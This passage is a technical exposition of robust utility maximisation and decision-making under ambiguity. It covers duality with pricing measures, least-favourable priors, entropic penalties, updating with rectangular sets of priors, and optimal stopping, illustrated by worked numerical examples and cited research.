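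If some payoffs are unavailable, many pricing measures agree with the prices of the traded assets. Marie-Claire Quenez developed a duality theory for this case in 2004, which Schied and Wu later extended. Under suitable conditions,

$$\sup_X\inf_Q E_Q[U(X)]=\inf_{y>0}\ \inf_{P^*,\,Q}\left\{E_Q\!\left[\tilde U\!\left(y\,\frac{dP^*}{dQ}\right)\right]+yw\right\},$$

where $P^*$ now ranges over all pricing measures. The right side is a joint minimisation, which is often easier than searching directly for a saddle point.

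The market with only cash and a share illustrates this. The share costs 100 and pays 60, 100 or 200, so the pricing measures have the form $(p,\ 1-1.4p,\ 0.4p)$. The priors are again the cautious prior (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the hopeful prior (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and their mixtures. For an investor with 100 and logarithmic utility, the joint minimum combines the cautious prior with the pricing measure (0.429, 0.400, 0.171). The investor puts 75 into the share and keeps 25 in cash, which gives the optimal payoffs of 70, 100 and 175. Under every prior, these payoffs are worth at least as much to the investor as a sure 106.3, compared with 108.7 in the complete market with state prices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

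The chosen pricing measure gives each unavailable payoff a price at which the investor would not want it even if it were for sale. An investor with square-root utility has the same worst prior but a different pricing measure, (0.446, 0.376, 0.178), and borrows 50 to put 150 into the share.

Gundel found a similar pattern in a market where the stock's Sharpe ratio depends on an outside factor that moves independently of the stock. The investor knows the stock's drift only up to a constant multiple between $b_1$ and $b_2$. For logarithmic utility, exponential utility and power utility with $\gamma$ below 1, the least-favourable multiple is the smallest. The pricing measures differ, however, because the one for logarithmic utility leaves the factor's distribution unchanged, while the other two change it.

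The joint minimum may not exist, even if there is only one prior. Gundel cites an example by Dmitry Kramkov and Walter Schachermayer in which prices are bounded and utility is logarithmic, but no pricing measure attains the minimum. Föllmer and Gundel (2006), in *Robust projections in the class of martingale measures*, found that a minimiser exists under mild conditions if the conjugate $\tilde U$ grows fast enough that $\tilde U(z)/z$ tends to infinity as $z$ grows. This holds when utility is finite for every negative amount of wealth, as with exponential utility. If the ratio tends to zero, as with logarithmic utility, one may need to search a larger class of extended pricing measures.

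An optimal plan can exist even when no ordinary pricing measure attains the minimum. Föllmer and colleagues report a theorem of Schied that gives an optimal plan and a worst-case prior under conditions on the set of priors and the utility function. Besides finite values, it is enough that $xU'(x)/U(x)$ stays below 1 as wealth grows. For square-root utility, this ratio is always 1/2.

*Duality in Robust Utility Maximization with Unbounded Claim via a Robust Extension* (Owari, 2011) extends the duality to investors who also receive an uncertain payment $B$, for utility functions that allow negative wealth. The payment adds the term $y\,E_{P^*}[B]$ to the minimisation. Owari uses the result to calculate the highest price at which buying a claim would not reduce an investor's robust value.

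### Arbitrage under the least-favourable prior

A problem-specific prior can assign probability zero to an event that has a positive price. Let three states again have prices of 1/3, and let the set of priors consist of (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.85, 0.05, 0.1) and their mixtures. For square-root utility, the least-favourable prior is (0.6, 0.4, 0). An investor with this prior and 1 in cash could sell a claim on the third state for 1/3 and be certain of ending with 4/3. This prior therefore implies an arbitrage that the market does not offer.

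The square-root investor buys payoffs of 2.077, 0.923 and 0, which are worth a sure 1.56 under (0.6, 0.4, 0). The third state is possible under (0.85, 0.05, 0.1), but the payoffs are worth more there, 1.62, because the first state is much more likely. The gain from selling claims on the third state is limited because final wealth cannot be negative. An investor with logarithmic utility would never accept a payoff of zero in a state that might occur, and the least-favourable prior for that investor gives the third state a probability of about 3.3%.

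Schied and Wu, in *Duality theory for optimal investments under model uncertainty*, showed that this effect can appear when priors can disagree about which events are impossible. Owari notes that the set as a whole can still exclude arbitrage even when individual priors allow it. In that case, no strategy that avoids losses under every prior has a chance of gain under any of them.

In an incomplete market, such a least-favourable prior may not determine the whole plan, because payoffs in states with zero probability under the prior don't affect the plan's expected utility. Föllmer and colleagues describe a remedy in which the investor computes the optimal payoff in the states with positive probability, sets it to zero elsewhere and buys the cheapest portfolio that pays at least this much in every state.

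Statisticians face the same difficulty when the hypotheses assign probability zero to different events. Arnold and Clerico (2026), in *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable*, derive explicit worst-case optimal e-values for one such problem.

### Sets of priors that are not compact

Suppose an investor in the index market knows only that the true mean of the standardised return $x$ is 1, and considers every distribution with this mean that gives probability zero to the events $P^*$ rules out. This set isn't compact. For each $n$, it contains a mixture that puts weight $1-1/n$ on $P^*$ and weight $1/n$ on a narrow distribution with mean $n$. Each mixture has mean 1, but as $n$ grows the mixtures approach $P^*$, which is not in the set because its mean is 0.

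Whether a least-favourable prior exists now depends on risk aversion. The table shows the results for a budget of 1.

| Relative risk aversion | Density of the least-favourable prior relative to $P^*$ | Payoff | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $1.460\,\max(x+0.481,\,0)$ | $0.986\,\max(x+0.481,\,0)^2$ | 2.163 |
| 1 | $e^{x-1/2}$ | $e^{x-1/2}$ | 1.649 |
| above 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

With logarithmic utility, the payoff's utility is $x-\tfrac12$, so expected utility is 0.5 under every distribution with mean 1. The square-root investor's prior assigns zero probability to every return below −0.481, although claims on those returns have a total price of 0.315. This prior therefore also allows arbitrage.

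If risk aversion exceeds 1, utility has an upper limit, so a tiny chance of an enormous payoff adds almost nothing to expected utility. The worst priors are close to $P^*$ and get their high mean from very rare, extreme returns. No plan can guarantee more than cash against all of them, although some plan is better than cash under any single prior in the set. The lower and upper values are equal, but no prior attains the upper one, so the robust choice does not maximize ordinary expected utility under any prior in the set.

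Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona (2014), in *Robust utility maximization without model compactness*, develop a theory for sets of priors defined by such moment constraints. They place the priors' densities in a function space that depends on the utility function and the market, and show that the utilities of the attainable payoffs form a weakly compact set. This replaces the requirement that the set of priors be compact. Under their conditions, the lower and upper values agree and an optimal plan exists.

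To guarantee a worst-case measure, their method also needs the function space to be reflexive. In a complete market, it is reflexive for suitable utility functions. For the square root, the space consists of densities with a finite chi-square divergence from $P^*$. They prove that in strictly incomplete markets the space is not reflexive, apart from some exceptional cases. A worst-case measure may still exist in those markets, but this method cannot prove it.

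Their formula for the worst-case measure in a complete market is easy to apply when the investor knows only a few averages. In the index example it amounts to

$$\frac{dQ_0}{dP^*}\;\propto\;(U^{-1})'(a+bx),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ ensure that the probabilities sum to 1 and that $x$ has the required mean. A search over all distributions thus reduces to a search for two numbers. With logarithmic utility, $U^{-1}$ is the exponential function, which gives the density in the second row of the table. The square-root density must also be set to zero wherever the formula would make it negative.

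### Priors without a common reference measure

The methods so far assume that one reference measure identifies the events that have probability zero under every prior, but no such measure exists when volatility is uncertain. In *Duality Theory for Robust Utility Maximisation*, Bartl, Kupper and Neufeld instead compare probability measures by the prices they assign to bounded payoffs that depend continuously on the price path.

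Their main condition requires the continuous payoffs that are affordable with a budget of 1 to be enough to identify all pricing measures. It also requires that, if a non-negative continuous payoff costs at most 1 under every pricing measure, some trading strategy with that budget produces at least that payoff. The robust problem then becomes a joint minimisation over priors and pricing measures, as in incomplete markets. The divergence is infinite if the pricing measure gives positive probability to an event that the prior rules out, so a prior with a volatility of 25% can only pair with a pricing measure that has the same volatility.

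Bartl and his co-authors verify this condition for continuous price paths when the possible drifts and variances form a convex and compact set and the variances are bounded away from zero. The result covers logarithmic, power and exponential utility. For utilities that fall to minus infinity at zero wealth, the proof needs *medial limits*, a way of assigning limits to sequences that don't converge. Their existence requires an axiom beyond the usual ones of set theory, such as Martin's axiom. With a common reference measure, a standard convergence theorem would suffice.

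In discrete time, *Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (2017) proves a duality result without a common reference measure and applies it to moment constraints and to sets defined by the Wasserstein distance. Carassus and Ferhoune (2023) prove directly, rather than through duality, that an optimal strategy exists, so an investor can have a robust optimum without first finding a least-favourable prior.

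### Utility functions that are not concave

An investor with a concave utility function never prefers a gamble to its average payoff, but one who wants to reach a target may. *Minimax identity with robust utility functional for a nonconcave utility* (Bahchedjioglou and Shevchenko, 2022) studies investors of the second kind in a complete market by replacing their utility function $U$ with its concave envelope, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $U$.

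If outcomes can be divided finely enough, an ordinary investor can reach the same expected utility with $U$ as with its concave envelope. Where the envelope lies above $U$, the investor can give some equally priced outcomes a higher payoff and others a lower one. The upper value of the robust problem is therefore the same for $U$ and its envelope. The lower and upper values agree for the envelope, but Bahchedjioglou and Shevchenko leave open whether they agree for $U$.

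The upper and lower values can differ. Let the outcome be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under $P^*$, and let the set contain every prior whose density relative to $P^*$ lies between 1/2 and 3/2. The investor has 0.5 to spend and gets a utility of 1 if final wealth is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to buy a claim that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if a chosen event occurs. Under $P^*$, any such claim pays with probability 1/2, and under any other prior the best one pays with a higher probability, so the upper value is 1/2. But whichever event the investor chooses, some prior in the set has a density of 1/2 throughout that event, which lowers its probability to 1/4, so the lower value is 1/4.

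The set contains $P^*$, so it has a universal measure for risk-averse investors, who would all hold cash. That measure doesn't work for the investor with a target. The extension of the reduction to risk seekers doesn't apply either, because it requires a likelihood ratio with a continuous distribution, and here the ratio is 1 everywhere.

The gap would disappear if the market also offered a bet on a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 under every prior. The investor could then pay 0.5 to receive 1 on heads, which would guarantee a success probability of 1/2. The gap would also disappear if the set consisted of finitely many such priors and their mixtures. By a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov, the investor could then find an event with a price of 0.5 and a probability of 1/2 under every prior.

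## What the equivalence says about preferences and beliefs

Schied's theorem establishes that a robust investor and an ordinary expected-utility investor who believes $Q_0$ choose the same option from a menu and give it the same value. It does not establish that they rank every pair of options alike. Schied calls it a striking consequence that the robust preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, yet lead to the same investments as Savage's theory with $Q_0$ as the subjective probability.

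Because the values agree at every budget, the two investors also agree on what access to the market is worth. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and a budget of 1. In the three-state market with prices (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a cap of 5/12 on each probability, investing that budget is worth a sure 1.014 to each of them, so both would rather have 1.02 in cash than invest.

### A ranking reversal

The two investors can disagree when they have fewer options. Suppose the market closes, leaving only a sure 0.98 and the payoff (2/3, 10/9, 5/3), which an investor who trusted the best estimate $P$ would have bought.

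| Option | Log utility under $Q_0$ | Lowest log utility over the set |
|---|---|---|
| (5/6, 7/6, 7/6), best in the open market | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| (2/3, 10/9, 5/3) | −0.013 | −0.040 |
| sure 0.98 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

The investor who believes $Q_0$ takes the risky payoff, while the robust investor takes the cash. Their disagreement is not visible in the open market, because both prefer the first row to either of the others.

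The risky payoff pays more in the good state than in the middling one, so its worst case is $G=(5/12,5/12,1/6)$, which makes the good state less likely than $Q_0$ does. An ordinary investor who believed $G$ would also take the cash. But in the open market, that investor would bet heavily on the middling state, which the robust investor would not do. To predict the robust investor's choices, one therefore needs to know the menu before picking a measure.

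### A probability that moves with prices

A person's belief about a state should not change because claims on that state become cheaper, unless the price carries information. But the least-favourable measure $Q_0$ does change with prices, because it is the worst case for the investor's bets, and those bets depend on which states are expensive. If the prices become (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the set of priors stays the same, $Q_0$ becomes (7/30, 0.35, 5/12). The probability of the first state falls from 0.417 to 0.233, although the investor has learned nothing about it.

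Two observed choices can therefore reveal that an investor is robust. An ordinary investor with logarithmic utility spends a share of the budget on each state equal to its probability, whatever the prices. The robust investor spends 41.7% of the budget on the first state at the old prices and 23.3% at the new ones, so no single belief explains both choices.

This test works only if the observer knows the utility function. An ordinary investor with a relative risk aversion of about 2.7 who believes (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) would make the same two purchases, (5/6, 7/6, 7/6) and (7/6, 7/6, 5/6).

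A better test compares the prices (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The robust investor buys (5/6, 7/6, 7/6) both times. An ordinary investor with a smooth, strictly concave utility function buys equal payoffs in two states only if their probabilities are in the same ratio as their prices. For the last two states, that ratio would have to be 3 to 2 in the first choice and 2 to 3 in the second, so no single belief fits both, whatever the investor's risk aversion. A utility function with a kink at 7/6 could still explain the pair, but each new budget would require another kink. In *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) developed a general method for testing whether purchases from many budgets fit a given model.

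### Why a single decision may reveal nothing

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility, such as ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds), but always *chooses* as if maximising expected utility. The argument uses a result that goes back to Wald: if an option is not optimal under any belief, some randomised choice among the available options is better in every state. So someone who can randomise, and who never takes an option when another choice is better in every state, always picks an option that is optimal under some belief.

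For example, suppose the small menu also includes the payoff (3/2, 9/10, 3/5). It is the reciprocal of the risky payoff, so its log utility in each state is the same number with the opposite sign. Its lowest expected log utility over the set is −0.189, and the robust chooser still takes the sure 0.98, whose log utility is −0.020. No belief explains this choice, because under any belief at least one of the two risky payoffs has an expected log utility of 0 or more. But a fair coin toss between them has an expected log utility of 0 in every state, so a robust chooser with a coin would choose the toss. An ordinary chooser might also choose it if their belief makes the two risky payoffs equally good.

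Howard Raiffa made this point against Ellsberg in 1961. In the open market, averaging the two payoffs makes the coin unnecessary.

The argument can also cover several decisions. Kuzmics (2014) argues in *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* that if people can throw dice to choose, experiments can test only whether they follow expected utility for known odds. The test with two price lists is consistent with this because it assumes that the investor treats the two purchases separately. But suppose a coin will decide whether the prices are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the investor plans both purchases in advance. The two separately robust purchases guarantee an average log utility of 0.014. A better plan is to buy (0.678, 1.072, 1.696) at the first prices and (1.696, 1.072, 0.678) at the second. Its average log utility is 0.070 in every state, so no prior can lower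 it. An ordinary investor with logarithmic utility who believes (0.339, 0.322, 0.339) would make exactly these purchases.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) shows that ordinary financial instruments can have the same effect. In a version of its example, an asset will be worth 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader, who may buy or sell at most one unit, thinks the chance of 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. At a known price between −0.5 and 0.5, the robust trader stays out of the market. Suppose instead that the trader must submit an order before learning the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and is independent of the asset's value. Whichever value the asset has, an order that buys below −0.5 and sells above 0.5 earns 0.375 on average, while one that buys at every negative price and sells at every positive price earns 0.5. The robust trader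 and an ordinary trader who thinks the two values are equally likely would both submit the second order.

The theorem covers risk-averse traders and prices that carry information. Every order that a robust trader chooses is also optimal for an ordinary trader with the same utility function and some belief. If the robust trader's set of beliefs is closed and convex, that belief can come from the set. The result holds only if the trader sticks to the order. At a price of −0.2, a robust trader who reconsidered would cancel the purchase.

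### Whether people hedge by randomising

The coin helps only if the chooser thinks of it as giving each state its own lottery, as though nature had fixed the state before the toss. After the toss, the chooser holds one of the two risky payoffs and faces the unknown odds again. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the standard framework assumes the state is resolved first. This assumption makes no difference under expected utility, but it rules out plausible forms of ambiguity aversion. Kota Saito has proposed a theory in which randomising may not help, as have Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang. Greinecker and Kuzmics object that such theories let people choose an option when another is better in every state.

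Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, ran an experiment with more than 400 people. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A correct bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. When participants picked a colour and made a single choice of bag, about 50% chose the known bag, giving up the chance of an extra 20 cents.

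In the other treatments, participants chose a bag for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted. Choosing the unknown bag both times then gives an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains. Only 25% to 29% chose the known bag for both colours. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the two choices as one decision. The order of the die throw and the draw made no difference.

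The argument from randomisation therefore describes many people when the experimenter supplies the die, but there is little sign that people randomise in their heads. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after participants had made their single choice. Under Saito's and Ke and Zhang's theories, this should make a mental coin toss useless, but participants chose much as before. Deliberate randomisation doesn't prove that someone is hedging either, since Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also trace it to indifference and to an inability to rank the options.

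### Entropic penalties

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a robust rule that does reproduce an entire expected-utility ranking. Instead of a fixed set of priors, it allows every measure $Q$ but adds a penalty for distance from a reference measure $P$:

$$V(X)=\min_Q\left\{E_Q[U(X)]+\frac1\theta\,E_Q\!\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}\right]\right\}.$$

The penalty is relative entropy, and a higher $\theta$ means less trust in $P$. The minimising measure gives each state a weight proportional to $P(\omega)\,e^{-\theta U(X(\omega))}$, so it shifts probability towards states with low utility. Substituting it gives

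$$V(X)=-\frac1\theta\ln E_P\!\left[e^{-\theta U(X)}\right],$$

a formula that Föllmer and colleagues state for monetary payoffs. $V$ ranks all options as an ordinary decision maker would who believes $P$ and has the utility function $-e^{-\theta U}$. With $U(x)=\ln x$ this is $-x^{-\theta}$, which has a relative risk aversion of $1+\theta$.

Schied's reduction changes the belief but keeps the utility function, and it preserves only the best choice. The entropic reduction changes the utility function instead of the belief, and it preserves the ranking on every menu and at every price. For example, with $\theta=1$, equal probabilities under $P$ and prices of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entropic investor buys (0.831, 1.073, 1.314). An ordinary investor who believes $P$ and has a relative risk aversion of 2 would buy the same, as would one with logarithmic utility who believes (0.415, 0.322, 0.263),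 the worst case for this payoff. If prices changed, the first ordinary investor would still match the entropic one, but the second generally would not.

Comparing bets with known and estimated odds can still reveal the penalty. Suppose a bet pays 2 or 1/2. If a fair coin decides the outcome, someone with logarithmic utility values the bet at a sure 1. If the probability of 1/2 is only an estimate, the penalty with $\theta=1$ lowers the value to 0.8. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would value the two bets equally. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) gives axioms for this rule and shows how to measure its parameters from observed choices.

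### Two ways to learn

When news arrives, an ordinary investor updates one belief by Bayes' rule and has no reason to change the original plan. The entropic investor can do the same with $P$. An investor with a set of priors could update either $Q_0$ or every prior in the set, and these methods can lead to different choices.

Suppose the investor in the market with a cap of 5/12 has bought (5/6, 7/6, 7/6) and then learns that the good state will not occur. Claims on the bad and middling states now cost 0.625 and 0.375, and the investor's holdings are worth 0.958. Updating $Q_0$ gives the bad state a probability of 0.543. An investor with this belief would still choose 5/6 in the bad state and 7/6 in the middling one, as originally planned.

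If the investor updates every prior instead, the probability of the bad state ranges from 0.286 to 0.714. This range includes the price, 0.625, so the robust choice is to stop betting and hold 0.958 in both states. But this investor ends up with (0.958, 0.958, 1.167), whose guaranteed log utility, judged before the news, is −0.010. Holding cash from the start would have guaranteed 0. Greinecker and Kuzmics point out that such an investor has reason to look for ways to commit to a plan and may even prefer to avoid news.

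Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, prove that the first method always supports the original minimax plan, meaning that the planned action is optimal under the updated prior after any data that are possible under the least-favourable prior. They warn that this rationalises the plan and that the updated prior need not describe anyone's beliefs.

The market illustrates this warning. If the original prices had been (0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5), the remaining claims would still cost 0.625 and 0.375 after the same news. But $Q_0$ would have been (0.365, 0.219, 0.417), and the updated probability of the bad state would be 0.625 instead of 0.543. So the updated "belief" about the two remaining states depends on the former price of a state that can no longer occur.

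Lim and Park's main example comes from Jörg Stoye. A trial assigns patients to an old or a new treatment by fair coin flips. On the old treatment, 550 of 1,000 patients recover, and on the new one, 99 of 100 do. The rule that minimises the largest possible regret nevertheless recommends the old treatment. It counts each failure of one treatment as a success of the other, so the new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points and the old one gets 550 + 1 = 551.

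Every least-favourable prior for this problem puts all its probability on the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023. The data suggest a difference of 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019, but no data can give probability to a difference that the prior rules out. Assigning patients by fair coin flips would almost never produce groups this unequal, and with equal groups the rule picks the treatment with more recoveries. But Lim and Park's simulations of trials with 1,000 patients show that the rule also conflicts with a conventional significance test in less extreme cases, especially when recovery rates are near 0 or 1.

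### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003) remove the conflict between planning and updating by requiring the set of priors to be *rectangular*, which means closed under pasting. Pasting combines the probabilities of the news from one prior with the probabilities after each piece of news from other priors, possibly a different one for each piece. The result must also belong to the set. The worst case over the whole future can then be found one step at a time, so updating every prior never gives a reason to abandon an optimal plan.

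The set with a cap of 5/12 is not rectangular for news about the good state. One of its priors gives the other two states a joint probability of 5/6, and another gives the bad state a share of 0.714 within that pair. Combining that joint probability with that share gives the bad state a probability of 0.595, which is above the cap. Adding all such combinations makes the set rectangular, but the enlarged set also contains the pricing measure, so the investor holds only cash from the start. Requiring consistency therefore lowers the guaranteed log utility from 0.014 to 0.

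Some of the added priors can be implausible. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives an example in which the first observation is a fair draw between L and R and carries no information about the second. The second observation is 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ under the first model and $1-\varepsilon$ under the second model. Every original prior gives the same forecast after L as after R, but the rectangular set also contains priors that use the first model after L and the second model after R. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a bet that the second observation will be 1 after L and 0 after R wins with probability 1/2 under every original prior, but only 0.1 under the worst added one.

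*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) adds that a set of priors can be rectangular when information arrives in one order but not when it arrives in another. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that, under a standard monotonicity condition, evaluating plans step by step implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome leaves the attitude to uncertainty unchanged.

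If the drift in the Black–Scholes market can change at any moment but stays between 3% and 9%, the set of priors is already rectangular, because switching from one allowed drift to another gives a third allowed drift. If the drift is constant but unknown, the set isn't rectangular, yet the investor still acts on a drift of 3% after any price history. So a universal measure can keep the investor's choices consistent even when the set of priors doesn't guarantee consistency.

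### Stopping under a worst-case measure

Deciding when to sell a house or exercise an option is a problem of optimal stopping. With one prior, the standard method is backward induction, which starts at the last date and compares stopping with waiting at each earlier one. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, shows how this method can fail with several priors.

In his example, a price moves up or down twice. Stopping after the first move pays 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. Waiting until the end pays 6 if the two moves differ and nothing otherwise. The probability of an upward move is either 1/3 at both dates or 2/3 at both. Always waiting has an expected payoff of 8/3 under either prior. But after an upward move, waiting is worth only 2 in the worst case, where the probability of another upward move is 2/3, so the decision maker stops and takes 3. Working backwards gives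 an initial value of 7/3. Someone offered 2.5 at the start would accept it under backward induction, although committing to wait guarantees a higher expected payoff.

If the set is rectangular, backward induction works. The pasted priors in this example include one under which the second move repeats the first with probability 2/3, so waiting is worth only 2 after either outcome. Committing to wait then guarantees only 2, so accepting 2.5 is right from both points of view.

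Riedel proves that a rectangular set of priors contains one that gives the same value as the robust problem at every date. The earliest optimal stopping time under that prior is also the earliest optimal one for the robust problem. He constructs the prior by working backward from the last date and pasting together the worst cases at each step.

When the payoff rises with each upward move, stochastic dominance implies that the worst case is the lowest allowed probability of an upward move at every date. Riedel applies this to a driver who wants to park close to a destination. If the driver knows only that between 1% and 2% of spaces are free, they should act as if the share were 1%, start looking 68 places before the destination and take the first free space. A driver who was sure of 2% would start looking only 34 places before it.

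The worst-case prior still depends on the payoff. The holder of a call option, which gains when the share rises, acts on the lowest probability of a rise. The holder of a put option acts on the highest, because a put gains when the share falls. A person who held each option in turn would look like two ordinary investors with different beliefs, and Riedel notes that this makes ambiguity aversion observable.

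The worst case can even change during a single problem, as Riedel (2009) found for barrier options in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*. If a put option comes into force only once the share price rises to a certain level, the holder fears a fall in the price before it reaches that level and a rise afterwards.
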